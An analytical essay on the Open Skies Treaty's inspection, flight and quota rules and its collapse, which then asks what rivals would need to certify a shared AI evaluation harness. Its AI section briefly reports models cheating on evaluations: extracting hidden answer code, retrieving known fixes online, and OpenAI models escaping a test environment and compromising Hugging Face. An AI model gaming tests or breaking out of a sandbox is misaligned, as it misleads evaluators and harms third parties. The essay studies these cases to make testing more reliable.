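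The visitors had 96 hours from their planned arrival to finish the observation flight. If the host asked for a demonstration flight over a calibration target first, the visitors could have up to 24 more hours. In a typical visit, according to Dunay and colleagues, the team arrived and the hosts inspected the aircraft on the first day, and the two sides agreed on the mission plan on the second. The aircraft flew on the third day and, if necessary, the fourth, and the team left on the fifth.

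Before the visitors left, both sides signed a mission report giving the route, the weather, the times and places at which each sensor operated, and roughly how much data it collected. The observing Party sent the report to all the other members within seven days of leaving. Members with nobody on the flight therefore received an account that both governments had accepted.

### When the host supplied the aircraft

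Russia could also have turned the Norwegian aircraft away and supplied one of its own, with Norwegians on board to direct the cameras. Members called this the taxi option. According to Dunay and colleagues, the Soviet military feared that other states would hide forbidden sensors in their aircraft, and the option was decisive in getting the military to accept the treaty. Baker and Shevardnadze, the American and Soviet foreign ministers, worked out the compromise at Irkutsk in August 1990. The Soviet Union would open its entire territory to observation, and any member could require visitors to use the host's aircraft.

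The visitors then had rights that matched those of the monitors. They could bring two flight representatives, an interpreter and one more representative for each sensor control station. Unlike the monitors, they could also direct the operation of the sensors or, if they told the host beforehand, operate the sensors themselves. The host was not responsible if the pictures turned out badly because the visitors had operated the sensors.

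The pre-flight inspection was narrower. The visitors could send five inspectors instead of ten, and they examined only the sensors and their associated equipment, since they had no reason to fear a hidden receiver on the host's own aircraft. If a sensor did not match its certificate, the visitors could accept a substitute, fly anyway, wait for a repair or cancel.

The taxi option is the part of the treaty that most resembles a national AI testing body testing its own country's models in front of foreign witnesses. This parallel is an inference, since Dunay and colleagues wrote only about aircraft. In both cases, the host uses its own equipment to keep a rival's equipment away from its secrets, and it gains if its own equipment performs badly, whether through a poor camera or weak elicitation.

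The treaty divided control of each flight between the host and the visitors. The host owned and flew the aircraft, which from January 2006 had to carry the full set of sensors, and the visitors chose the route and decided when to record. In an AI test on the same pattern, the host's staff would run the certified harness on their own computers, with the full agreed allowance of time and tokens. Foreign officials would choose which of the agreed tasks to run and tell the staff when to start.

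The visitors' right to operate the sensors would be harder to copy. An aerial camera records only what lies below a route both sides agreed to in advance, whereas a person who can type freely to a model can ask it about anything. A host would probably insist that visitors choose from a fixed set of tasks and have its own staff type the prompts.

Under the taxi option, the host also paid to operate the aircraft, a cost that visitors covered when they brought their own. In 2002 and 2003 Russia let France, Britain and the United States use their own aircraft on three flights that started near Moscow, which Dunay and colleagues took as a sign that its position was softening. Three flights are not much evidence, but they show that Russia, which had insisted on the taxi option, did not always use it.

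### From the camera to the archive

Under Article IX of the treaty, the crew could not transmit data during the flight, and everything the sensors recorded had to stay on board until the flight ended. Dunay and colleagues explain that the negotiators wanted to prevent a state from using live pictures to aim an attack. The procedure left at least a day between taking the pictures and handing them over.

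After the crew removed a roll of film from the camera, both sides watched it go into a container and sealed the container. If the host arranged the laboratory, the technicians had to develop the film within three days of the aircraft's arrival at the point of exit. If the visitors arranged it, the technicians had ten days after the aircraft left the country. The other side could send two officials to watch the technicians unseal, develop, copy and store the film. The officials could be citizens of that side who already lived in the country where the laboratory was, if they were on its list of approved staff.

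Officials could bring thermometers, stopwatches, litmus paper and chemical test equipment to the laboratory, because poor processing could ruin a good negative. The two sides first developed a test strip marked with 21 known shades of grey. Unless they agreed otherwise, they could not develop the flight film until the strip matched the laboratory owner's specification.

The treaty also set rules for who got the original negatives. If there was only one, the observing Party kept it and the observed Party could take a first-generation duplicate, a copy made directly from the original to preserve as much detail as possible. If the aircraft carried duplicate cameras and produced two negatives, the side that had not supplied the aircraft chose first, so a state gained nothing by fitting one good camera and one poor one, since the other side could take the better film.

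The pictures were not public, and members did not automatically receive copies after each flight. A member that wanted pictures read the mission report, decided which ones would be useful and asked the observing Party for first-generation duplicates. The request had to name the flight, the sensor, the part of the recording and the format. The member also had to notify the observed Party of the request and pay an agreed price. Labels on the film recorded the aircraft's position and height above the ground, so a state that received a copy could compare that height with the camera's certified minimum.

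Only state agencies could have the pictures, and members could use them only for the purposes of the treaty. This later led to a dispute over whether members could pass pictures to a state that had left. However, organisations responsible for preventing conflicts or managing crises could request special flights over a state that consented, and they received the data from those flights. Dunay and colleagues already thought in 2004 that the limits on access looked somewhat outdated, because commercial satellites were taking pictures almost as sharp.

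The Soviet Union had pressed hardest for sharing. From the beginning of the negotiations it demanded "equality in acquiring and in access to information", which some other delegations were not enthusiastic about. Dunay and colleagues quote a note prepared for the Duma, the Russian parliament, which counted the pictures Russia could obtain from other members' flights as well as its own. According to the note, the treaty would make up for some of the West's superiority in gathering information, at very little expense. Sharing appealed to Russia because its sensors were weaker, and a state with better sensors has less reason to want it.

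### How many flights, and for whom

The treaty gave each member a passive quota, the number of flights it had to accept each year, and an active quota, the number it could make. The United States had a passive quota of 42, and Russia and Belarus, which had formed a group, shared a passive quota that was also 42. Canada, Germany, France, Britain, Italy, Turkey and Ukraine each had 12. In the early years, the members capped these quotas at 75%, rounded down.

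Members could request fewer flights than others had to accept. The table gives the first distribution of flights, which covered the period to the end of 2003. Its last two columns count the flights that Annex A lists for each member.

| Member | Full passive quota | Cap in the first years | Flights others could make over it | Flights it could make |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 42 | 31 | 4 | 9 (one shared with Canada) |
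| Russia and Belarus | 42 | 31 | 28 | 26 |
| Ukraine | 12 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Britain | 12 | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Hungary | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Iceland | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Almost everyone wanted to fly over Russia and Ukraine, and Dunay and colleagues write that this made the quotas hard to negotiate. The three remaining places in the quota for Russia and Belarus were for Sweden and Finland, which the members expected to join the treaty. By contrast, only Russia and Belarus claimed flights over the United States, and no NATO member claimed a flight over another.

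Any member could claim as many flights over another as that member had over it, but it could also choose to use its flights elsewhere. The United States had eight flights over Russia and Belarus, which had only four over the United States because they had spread their 26 flights over eleven members, counting Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg as one.

The members reviewed the distribution of flights every autumn in the OSCC. If requests for flights over a state exceeded its quota, the interested members had to agree on how to divide them. If they could not agree within three weeks, the previous year's distribution stayed in force, so a dispute over one state's quota could not stop all flights. No member could use more than half of another's passive quota, which left flights available for smaller states.

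Many of those states had no observation aircraft. They could borrow one that another member had certified, and the flight might then carry people from three countries, with the owner's crew joined by the borrower's representatives and the observed Party's monitors. They could also send their own people on another state's mission or share a flight, as Italy and Turkey planned to do over Ukraine. If the host chose the taxi option, they did not need to bring an aircraft. The note for the Duma suggested that Russia could recover some of its costs by leasing aircraft to members that had none.

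Small states could also pool their flights. The members of the Western European Union, a defence organisation, formed a group that could redistribute flights among themselves, although each still had to accept its own share of flights over its territory. Georgia, Iceland and Portugal asked for no flights in the first distribution, but they could still read the report of every flight and order the pictures.

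## How well did the treaty work, and why did the two largest parties leave?

Russia made the first flights under the treaty in August 2002, over Britain on the 8th and over Germany the following week, according to the Arms Control Association's *Open Skies Flights Begin*. The crews were well practised by then. In *Cooperative transparency*, Spitzer (2019) estimates that there were over 400 trial flights in the previous ten years, slightly more than other estimates. Hartwig Spitzer, a Hamburg physicist, helped write the study by Dunay and colleagues and later attended the OSCC's sensor group as an observer. He favours the treaty but also lists its failures.

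By 2020 the members had made 1,517 flights, according to 16 retired commanders and defence ministers in *The ELN's group statement on saving the Open Skies Treaty* (European Leadership Network). Frank (2020), in *An Open Question*, counts 1,194 flights between 2007 and 2019, or about a hundred a year excluding 2018, when regular flights stopped.

Most of the flights crossed the old East-West divide. Spitzer (2018), in *The Open Skies Treaty as a transparency regime*, explains that NATO members agreed, at Washington's initiative, not to fly over one another. Hungary and Romania, which had opened their skies to each other in 1991, had to end that arrangement when they joined the alliance. In 2017 Russia made 42 flights over NATO states, including seven over the United States, and the Americans made 16 over Russia and Belarus. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg made no flights and took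 part only by letting others photograph their territory.

### What the pictures were good for

Outsiders can't easily judge how useful the photographs were, because governments don't release them, but one early case is fairly clear. Frank recounts that just before the signing of the 1990 treaty that capped tanks and other conventional weapons in Europe, the Soviet Union moved or reassigned a great deal of equipment to keep it out of reach of the treaty's inspectors. The inspectors could not go east of the Urals, but Open Skies aircraft could, and Spitzer writes that some of the trial flights produced relevant information about equipment that Russia had moved there.

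The treaty faced a harder test in 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea and war began in eastern Ukraine. Spitzer counts about twenty Western missions on the Russian side of the Ukrainian border between April and July. Ukraine also asked other members to fly over its territory to reveal Russian activity there. *Making a Better Treaty on Open Skies* (Jones, 2021) quotes a later statement by Joe Biden that the United States and its partners had used the images to support Ukraine and disprove Russian disinformation. Russian officials cited the flights as evidence of Russia's openness, according to Frank, and presented images from one of them.

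The photographs did not settle the argument about what Russia was doing, and unarmed aircraft could not enter the war zone. But the flights gave governments pictures they could show one another. Jones, who also wrote a history of the treaty's negotiation, points out that the United States may know from secret sources that something is happening but be unable to prove it without revealing those sources.

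Some of these flights were "extraordinary" ones, which did not count against the quotas. This allowed one over Ukraine on 6 December 2018, even though there were no regular flights that year. Ukraine had requested it after Russia attacked Ukrainian naval vessels in the Black Sea. The treaty also let international organisations request such flights, but Spitzer wrote in 2019 that the members had never negotiated or used that procedure.

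### Quarrels over where aircraft could fly

The treaty required every member to open all of its territory to observation flights, but some territory stayed closed. Spitzer's list of offenders starts with the United States. It did not open Hawaii until 2007, and it took until 2016 to submit the declarations that Russia needed to fly over Guam, which has a major military base, and other small islands. Russia first flew over Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands in 2019. Spitzer considers the matter resolved.

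A dispute over Georgia lasted longer and did more damage. The treaty bars flights within 10 km of the border with a non-member state. After its war with Georgia in 2008, Russia recognised the breakaway regions of Abkhazia and South Ossetia as independent states and argued that the rule applied along its borders with them. In May 2010 it rejected an American and Romanian flight plan that would have entered the 10 km strip beside Abkhazia.

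The military loss was small, because a panoramic camera flown high enough can see well past 10 km. But any member that accepted Russia's reading would have been treating the two regions as countries, which hardly any other government did. In April 2012 Georgia responded by refusing to allow any more flights over its territory in which Russians took part. Jones notes that the treaty does not permit this either.

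For several years the other members worked around the problem by arranging the yearly distribution of flights so that Russia never received one over Georgia. This broke down in the autumn of 2017, when Russia pressed for a flight over Georgia and Georgia rejected the entire distribution. Although the treaty provided for a fallback to the previous year's distribution, no regular flights took place in 2018, and crews kept in practice with training flights. On 22 October 2018 the members agreed on a slightly altered distribution, again without a Russian flight over Georgia, and they resumed regular flights in 2019.

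Spitzer and Jones give that account. The Arms Control Association's *Open Skies Treaty Flights Resume in 2019* (2019) instead cites a dispute over on-board observers. Both may describe the same dispute, because Georgia objected in its 2012 letter to any Russian participation in flights over its territory.

An earlier dispute also kept the Open Skies Consultative Commission (OSCC) from taking any decisions from January 2011 to July 2012. Greece insisted that each agenda mention Cyprus's old application to join the treaty, and Turkey objected.

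Crimea raised the same question of sovereignty as Abkhazia. In May 2014 Russia invited the other members to fly over the peninsula as part of their missions over Russia and named an airfield there as a refuelling stop. The others refused, because accepting would have implied that Crimea was Russian. Treaty flights therefore stopped photographing the naval base at Sevastopol.

The most prominent dispute in the American case for leaving was over Kaliningrad, a Russian region on the Baltic separated from the rest of the country by Poland and Lithuania. Russia keeps part of its Baltic fleet there, along with Iskander missiles that can carry nuclear warheads. In 2014 a Polish flight went back and forth over the region and badly disrupted civilian air traffic. Russia announced in June that flights could cover no more than 500 km over Kaliningrad. Before that, a flight from Kubinka, near Moscow,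 could spend much more of its permitted 5,500 km there.

Russia said 500 km was enough to photograph up to 98% of Kaliningrad in one flight. The United States said it was about half the distance needed for full coverage, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Conducts Special Open Skies Flight*. Simple arithmetic supports the American claim. Kaliningrad has an area of about 15,100 square kilometres, so an aircraft limited to 500 km would have to photograph a strip 30 km wide, even with no overlap or turns. The widest strip the American panoramic film camera covered was about 23 km. Spitzer thought one flight could photograph the whole region only from an altitude of 10 km under an almost cloudless sky, but could usually reach most of the military sites whose locations were already known.

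Russia's legal position was also weak because the treaty gives observation flights priority over regular air traffic. Jones, who is generally critical of Washington's conduct, writes that Russia stretched the rules on flight distances "to the breaking point." The observing states protested in Vienna but complied with the limit.

In September 2017 the United States announced restrictions of its own, starting in January. It limited Russian flights over Hawaii to 900 km and closed some airfields to overnight stops. Russia closed three airfields to American flights in return. The American limits still let Russia photograph all US territory. They were meant to inconvenience Russia and bring it back into compliance.

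Andrea Thompson, a senior State Department official, told the Senate in September 2018 that Russia had resolved one violation and hinted that it might resolve another, but would not change its 500 km limit on flights over Kaliningrad. In February 2020 Russia let Estonia, Lithuania and the United States fly about 505 km over the region. Jones takes this as a sign that Russia might have been giving up the limit, but five extra kilometres is weak evidence for that. Three months later the United States gave notice that it was leaving the treaty.

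### Quarrels over cameras

The disputes over equipment were shorter. The OSCC began serious work on digital cameras in 2006 and settled the rules for certifying them in 2010. The treaty let it update the permitted sensors without parliaments ratifying an amendment. In 2013 Russia became the first member to present a digital system, which a small Moscow company had built from forty little cameras with consumer chips and lenses.

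The United States then took eight months to sign the certification document. Spitzer attributes the delay to American agencies that suspected the camera could gather more than the old ones. TASS's *US certifies Russia's new surveillance equipment for Open Skies flights* names the Pentagon as the opponent. Officials who wanted to sign argued that 30 cm resolution is the same from a digital camera as from film, and they won. The United States approved the system by the start of June 2014, and Russia used it on a treaty flight in July.

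Spitzer concedes the opponents' point that colour and digital files make a picture more useful even if it is no sharper. But any member could buy the same kind of equipment, and the United States had been calling for digital cameras since 2005.

In September 2018 Russia presented a new aircraft, the Tu-214, for certification at Kubinka. Twenty-three countries took part, and all but the United States signed the final document on 11 September. The head of the American delegation gave no reason, citing "direct instructions from Washington", according to a Russian defence official quoted in The Moscow Times' *U.S. Denies Russian Plane Permission for Reconnaissance Flights, Official Says*. KBZK's *US changes course to allow Russian surveillance flyover* (2018) reports that an American official told CNN discussions in Washington were continuing.

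Nothing suggests that the examiners had found a fault. The members had already approved the same camera for two other types of Russian aircraft, according to Reif's *U.S. Reverses Course on Open Skies Treaty* (2018). Thompson told the Senate on 18 September that the government had needed to consult more technical experts. Within about a day, the government told the other members that it would sign, and it signed before the end of the month. The State Department then said the review had confirmed that the aircraft and its sensor met all the treaty's requirements, according to Defense News' *US reverses course certifies Russian Open Skies aircraft* (2018). The delay had little practical effect on Russia because nobody was making regular flights that year.

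Spitzer, who followed the treaty from the beginning, describes no aircraft or camera that failed certification on technical grounds. States flew long series of tests at home before inviting others to examine their equipment, and the examination mostly set a minimum flying height rather than passing or failing the equipment. This record shows that rival engineers could agree on a measurement, but it is weak evidence that they would have caught a state determined to cheat.

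American politicians also tried to use sensor certification to put pressure on Russia in the access disputes. The US defence act for 2019 barred the government from spending money on OSCC votes to approve infrared or radar sensors unless the president certified that Russia was fully complying with the treaty. This could have hurt an ally more than Russia, since Germany was fitting a thermal camera to its new Airbus. President Trump signed the act but added a statement reserving his authority over such matters.

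The camera disputes were easier to resolve than the dispute over Abkhazia because the members had all agreed on a resolution limit of 30 cm, and both sides had watched how it was measured. Washington could delay, but it had no technical finding to justify refusing any longer. No measurement could settle whether Abkhazia was a country. The treaty also had no court, and a member with a grievance could block decisions in the OSCC indefinitely.

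The treaty's daily work held up much better than the politics around it. Russian and Western officers kept inspecting aircraft, flying together and copying images through the annexation of Crimea and four years of war in the Donbas. It is an inference that this carries over to AI, but if it does, rivals who had certified a test harness together could probably keep using it when relations were bad. They would be more likely to disagree about which models foreign testers could access than about the harness.

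### The American case for leaving

Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced on 21 May 2020 that the United States would withdraw, and the country gave formal notice the next day. All 34 members discussed the withdrawal by video in July. It took effect on 22 November 2020, after the presidential election and before Biden took office.

Pompeo mainly accused Russia of having "flagrantly and continuously violated the treaty", and said the US might stay if Russia returned to compliance. The Kaliningrad limit and the strip along the Georgian border were real restrictions that other members also opposed, but it is less clear that they had become worse. According to Jones, the State Department expressed only "concerns" about them in its annual compliance reports until Trump took office, then began to accuse Russia of violations although the facts had not changed. Jones thinks the administration wanted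 to leave anyway, and groups the decision with its departures from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the Iran nuclear deal and the Paris climate agreement.

The administration also said that Russia was getting too much out of the flights. Pompeo claimed that Russia used the images to plan precision strikes on critical infrastructure in the United States and Europe. American officials declined to give examples and acknowledged that photographing a power station did not break the treaty. Jones adds that the United States itself had insisted on a right to photograph anything during the treaty negotiations.

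Russia did have better equipment by then, with new aircraft and digital cameras. The two American aircraft dated from the 1960s, and several recent missions had ended early because of technical faults. The gap came mostly from American budgets. Russia's modernisation had cost about $220 million, and in 2018 Congress approved a request for $222 million to buy two new American aircraft, but the United States left the treaty before it had them. Russia and Belarus made more than 87% of their flights over Europe and Canada, by Frank's count, so the United States was not Russia's main target.

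The remaining argument was that satellites had made the flights unnecessary. American officials told the allies that high-quality commercial images had become widely available since 2002, according to a press report copied in Doppeladler's *"Treaty on Open Skies" vor dem Aus*. The argument is strong for the United States, which has the best reconnaissance satellites in the world. Senator Bob Corker, a Republican, more or less accepted it during the 2018 halt, saying, "We can live without that data, but it hurts the 32 other countries".

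Most of the replies were about those other countries. The Moscow Times (2021) reported that researchers in Hamburg, including Moritz Kütt, had warned that most European NATO allies had no reconnaissance satellites. A dozen European governments said in a joint statement that they regretted the withdrawal and that the treaty was still useful.

Spitzer makes the technical case for aircraft. By 2019 the best commercial satellites had roughly matched the treaty's 30 cm resolution, so aircraft no longer offered sharper pictures. But they could still fly under cloud, and they were cheap. Germany rented Sweden's aircraft for about 50,000 euros a flight, not counting its own team's pay, and one flight could photograph 30 to 50 military sites. A single satellite image ordered at short notice could cost several thousand dollars. At $3,000 each, images of 40 sites would cost $120,000.

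Spitzer also mentions thermal images, where aircraft would easily outperform commercial satellites. Treaty members had mostly not gained this advantage yet. Germany was the first member to acquire a thermal camera system, and the OSCC had not yet agreed on a new procedure for certifying it.

His best argument is that Open Skies images were easier to trust than commercial satellite images. A commercial operator collects and processes its images alone, using undisclosed methods, so customers have to take its word that nobody altered them. Both sides handled the Open Skies images, and a representative of a British satellite company told a London seminar in 2017 that the satellite industry could not match this. The advantage matters only when someone is likely to dispute an image. Satellite images are enough for a government that wants to count the tanks at a base for its own purposes.

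### Russia and the shared images

Russia at first said that it regretted the American decision and wanted to stay, on two conditions. It wanted the remaining members to promise not to give the United States images from their flights, and it wanted a guarantee that it could still photograph American bases in countries such as Germany and Britain.

The first condition follows from the way the treaty worked. Suppose Poland photographed a Russian missile base in 2021 and gave the pictures to the United States. The United States would then have images of Russia without allowing Russian flights over its own territory. Sharing the pictures would arguably have breached the treaty's existing limits on their use, but Russia had no way to check what another government did with its images.

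The allies would not give the extra promise. According to Jones, they were reluctant to set a precedent by letting one member demand assurances beyond those in the treaty. They regarded the question of bases as already settled, because it covers all of a member's territory. An American official told Jones that Washington had asked its allies only for advance notice of Russian flights over US bases.

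Jones leaves open whether Russia was sincerely worried or was trying to divide the United States from its allies. An American return would have solved both problems, and he suspects that Russia's main aim may have been to regain flights over the United States. On 15 January 2021, five days before Biden's inauguration, Russia announced that it was starting its own withdrawal procedures. Its statement referred to the "balance of interests" that the American exit had upset.

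Biden had called the US withdrawal short-sighted, but returning would have been difficult. Lawyers disagreed about whether he could rejoin based on the Senate's 1993 approval or would need a new two-thirds vote, which Republican senators would almost certainly have denied him. In May 2021 his administration told Moscow that it would not rejoin. President Putin signed the law on Russia's exit on 7 June (Isachenkov 2021, *Putin confirms Russian exit from Open Skies Treaty*), and Russia left in December.

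### The treaty in 2026

The treaty still has 32 members, and the OSCC meets every month in Vienna and distributes flight quotas every year, according to the OSCE's *Open Skies Consultative Commission*. Finland and Sweden have joined NATO since Russia left, so 28 of the 32 now belong to the alliance, all except Belarus, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia and Ukraine.

Between May and September 2026, Bosnia's defence ministry announced four observation flights over the country. Germany led the first, with Croatia, France, the Czech Republic and Hungary, according to Avaz's *Najavljen promatrački let nad Bosnom i Hercegovinom* (2026). Turkey, Britain and Slovakia followed in June. Canada and Germany planned the third, with Norway and Sweden, according to Mondo's *Njemački „erbas" od ponedjeljka nad BiH*. Romania took the fourth, in September, with Spain, Portugal and the Benelux countries, according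 to RTV SLON's *Od 7. do 11. septembra promatrački let iznad BiH* (2026).

The announcements describe the same procedure that members rehearsed in the 1990s, with inspections, joint planning and a host team on board. Each time, the ministry told citizens there was no reason to worry. Few of these visitors have reason to fear the Bosnian army, so the flights are good practice but do not test whether the procedure can still reassure rivals.

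Bosnia also chaired the treaty's Fifth Review Conference, in Vienna in October 2025. Eight Nordic and Baltic members condemned Russia's war against Ukraine in their closing statement (Permanent Mission of Iceland in Vienna, *OSCC Review Conference*, 2025). Belarus, an ally of Russia which had shared a quota with it, told the conference that it intended to stay in the treaty despite what it called some countries' politicisation of the situation (BelTA, *MFA*, 2025).

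## What would have to be certified in an AI test?

Members of the Open Skies Treaty could check cameras against a 30 cm resolution limit. Governments that wanted to certify an AI test together would first have to agree on what they were certifying, because a test score depends on both the model and the harness, and testers disagree about where one ends and the other begins.

### One model, several scores

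ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small puzzle games without instructions. A model has to work out the rules by playing, and its score compares the number of moves it needs with the number people need. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports two scores for OpenAI's leading model on the same games. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

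The two harnesses differ mainly in what the model retains. Under the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. This difference affected the score more than reasoning effort did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% under the Provider Adapter, 34 points above its best result under the Standard harness. There, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on reasoning effort, and "low" did worse than "none".

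OpenAI had already run into this with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the model scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, which discarded its private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI's engineers kept the reasoning and condensed old messages instead of dropping them, the score rose to 38.3%. A rival might discount this result on its own because OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize later measured a 37-point increase for Astra from a similar change.

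Both of Astra's scores are correct, but they measure different things. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter to see how well a model does with the features its maker built for it. A government worried about what criminals could do with Astra would need the Provider Adapter score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news outlets, including TNW itself, widely compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, though Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

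A score can also change after the test is over if the scoring rule changes. METR (2026), an American organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, counted in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated on many tasks. In one it extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. Counting the cheating attempts as failures, as METR normally does, gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270.

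METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. The 95% confidence interval around the middle figure ran from 13 to 11,400 hours, or from less than two working days to more than five working years.

### What a certificate would have to fix

The certificate would first have to identify the test's tasks by version. SWE-bench Pro is a widely used set of 731 programming tasks taken from the history of real software projects. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of them are broken. An automated review found 200 bad tasks, and a human review, in which five engineers checked each task, found 249. Some of the tasks' tests rejected working programs over details that the instructions did not mention, and others passed incomplete programs.

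If no answer could pass a broken task, the highest possible score would be about 70%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, whether by luck, through lax tests or by finding the original answer.

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had similar trouble. In May 2026 a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* announced a new version that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Scores on the old and new versions are therefore results of different tests, although both are called FrontierMath.

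The certificate would also have to cover the prompts, the tools and the scaffold that connects the model to them. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, ran the same models on SWE-bench Pro with two scaffolds. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that OpenAI's models did better with OpenAI's own Codex program than with a bare command line, by 4% for GPT-5.4 and 25% for GPT-5. The drafters would have to define *harness* carefully, because it sometimes means only the apparatus that supplies the task, starts the agent and scores the result, as in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026). A certificate that used this definition would leave out the scaffold, which produced the 25% gap.

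Certification would also have to cover the budget and the number of attempts. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) had the open coding model DeepSWE-preview attempt 500 programming tasks ten times each. On average it solved 34.4% of them in a single attempt. Given five attempts, it would solve 52.9% at least once, but only 15.5% all five times. A government could accurately quote 52.9% to alarm people or 15.5% to reassure them.

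The computer that runs the test also matters. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran a set of command-line tasks called Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six allowances of memory and processing power. *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the score was 6 points higher with the most generous allowance than with the strictest. Up to about three times the recommended amount, extra resources mostly kept the test environment from crashing. Beyond that, the model began to solve tasks that it couldn't solve before, for example by installing large software packages. Anthropic therefore recommends that test makers state two figures for each task: the resources guaranteed to the model and the limit at which the system shuts it down.

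A model connected to the internet may look up the answer. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, by Jain at Cursor, which sells a coding assistant, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 retrieved the known fix in 63% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks it solved, usually from the public web and sometimes from the project's own records. When Cursor cut off the web and removed the records, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor prefers its own benchmark and so has some interest in discrediting this one, but its own model lost even more, 20.7 points, which makes the finding easier to believe. Isolation also protects outsiders. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that in 2026 OpenAI models escaped a test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

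As METR's three numbers show, the scoring rule would have to specify how to score a model that cheats. It would also have to specify who decides whether the model cheated. Testers often use a second AI model as the judge. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* reports that two such judges disagreed with human reviewers about 23% and 28% of the time in tests run jointly by members of the Network.

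Elicitation is the hardest item to write down because it is work people do, which can't be listed like a setting. A certificate could at least fix a procedure for it. UK AISI recommends trying different settings for each model on a few representative tasks before the full test, and setting the token limit past the point where more tokens stop helping. Rivals could also agree on how many days testers work on elicitation and whether the model's developer may supply a scaffold. Testers could then certify each combination of scaffold and settings separately, as the Open Skies inspectors did with cameras, films and filters.

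### Annex D for a harness

The third column below is an inference from the certification steps in Annex D of the treaty. The last column lists the closest existing equivalents.

| Step | Open Skies | Matching step for a harness | Nearest existing practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 60 days ahead, to every member | The same, naming the harness version and the dates | None known between rivals |
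| Technical file | 14 days ahead, describing every part of each sensor | All prompts, tools, budgets, software versions and scoring code | Some test makers publish nearly all of this |
| Inspection | Up to 24 hours with the aircraft, with panels removed | Foreign engineers read the code and run it on their own machines | Public software such as Inspect and Harbor |
| Measurement | Flights over calibration targets | Joint runs on reference models | Checks against published scores |
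| Reading the result | Ten inspectors, highest and lowest readings dropped | Several graders mark the same transcripts, outliers dropped | Panels of reviewers in one-off audits |
| Report | A single joint report that gives Hmin | A single signed report that gives the agreed score and tolerance | Joint reports by members of the Network |
| Changes | 90 days' notice and a new certification | A frozen, fingerprinted version, with rules for recertifying | Terminal-Bench's version numbers |
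| Doubts | Demonstration flight | A right to demand a repeat of the reference runs | None known |

Suppose Britain wanted China to accept its test of whether models can break into computer networks. Writing the technical file would be the easy part. Epoch AI already publishes something close to one for FrontierMath, with the exact prompt, a limit of 1,000,000 tokens, the point at which the model must submit an answer (660,000 tokens), a 30-second limit on each program the model runs, and the version numbers of eight software libraries.

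Chinese engineers could then examine the code more thoroughly than anyone ever examined an Open Skies camera, because they could take a complete copy home and run it. Much of the shared software already exists. Inspect is the British institute's public framework for writing and running evaluations, and *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes how testers from Britain, Australia and the European Union used it to run the same hacking tasks. Model providers format their outputs differently, so the testers converted them to Inspect's standard format for messages and tool calls. One of their two task sets came from code that the American centre had put online.

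Written standards are less advanced than the software. NIST (2026), the American standards institute, reports that members of the Network reached a preliminary consensus on automated evaluations in San Diego in December 2025. A draft guide followed, open for comment until the end of March 2026, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), named with the Network's initials, leaves out tests of agents, meaning models that use tools and carry out long tasks. It refers readers to other documents for those, including the NIST draft and a protocol by METR. Hacking tests are tests of agents, so the evaluations that rivals worry about most have the weakest common standards. A Chinese official might also notice that when NIST announced the consensus, it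 promised that the American centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network.

Several graders would then mark the transcripts, as ten inspectors once read the negatives. Because each mark is pass or fail, a majority vote would serve the same purpose as dropping the highest and lowest readings. With five graders, one dishonest grader could change a mark only where the other four were split two to two.

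A cryptographic fingerprint would show whether a certified harness had changed, whereas some doubt always remained about certified aircraft. The fingerprint is a short string computed from a set of files, and changing a single character in any of them produces a different string. If the signed report contained the harness's fingerprint, any party could check in seconds that a tester was using the certified version.

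The parties would still need a rule for deciding which changes require a new certification. They could borrow the rule behind Terminal-Bench's version numbers, which have three parts. The first part goes up when the tasks, prompts, tools or computing resources change, and testers must then rerun the models. The second goes up when only the scoring changes, and testers can regrade the old runs. The third goes up for changes that leave old results valid, such as corrected documentation.

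### Reference models

The parties would have to establish a reference model's score by experiment, because a model has no property that anyone can measure directly, whereas inspectors could check a calibration target with a ruler. Each party would run the model many times through the certified harness on its own machines, and the average would become the agreed score. If a laboratory's reference run later came out far from that score, the laboratory and any observers would know that something in its setup was different.

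Every party would have to be able to download the reference model. They can fingerprint the files of a downloaded model, but a company can change a model on its own servers without telling anyone, and even an unchanged model may perform differently there. Anthropic has noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because of server traffic, though it has not measured the effect.

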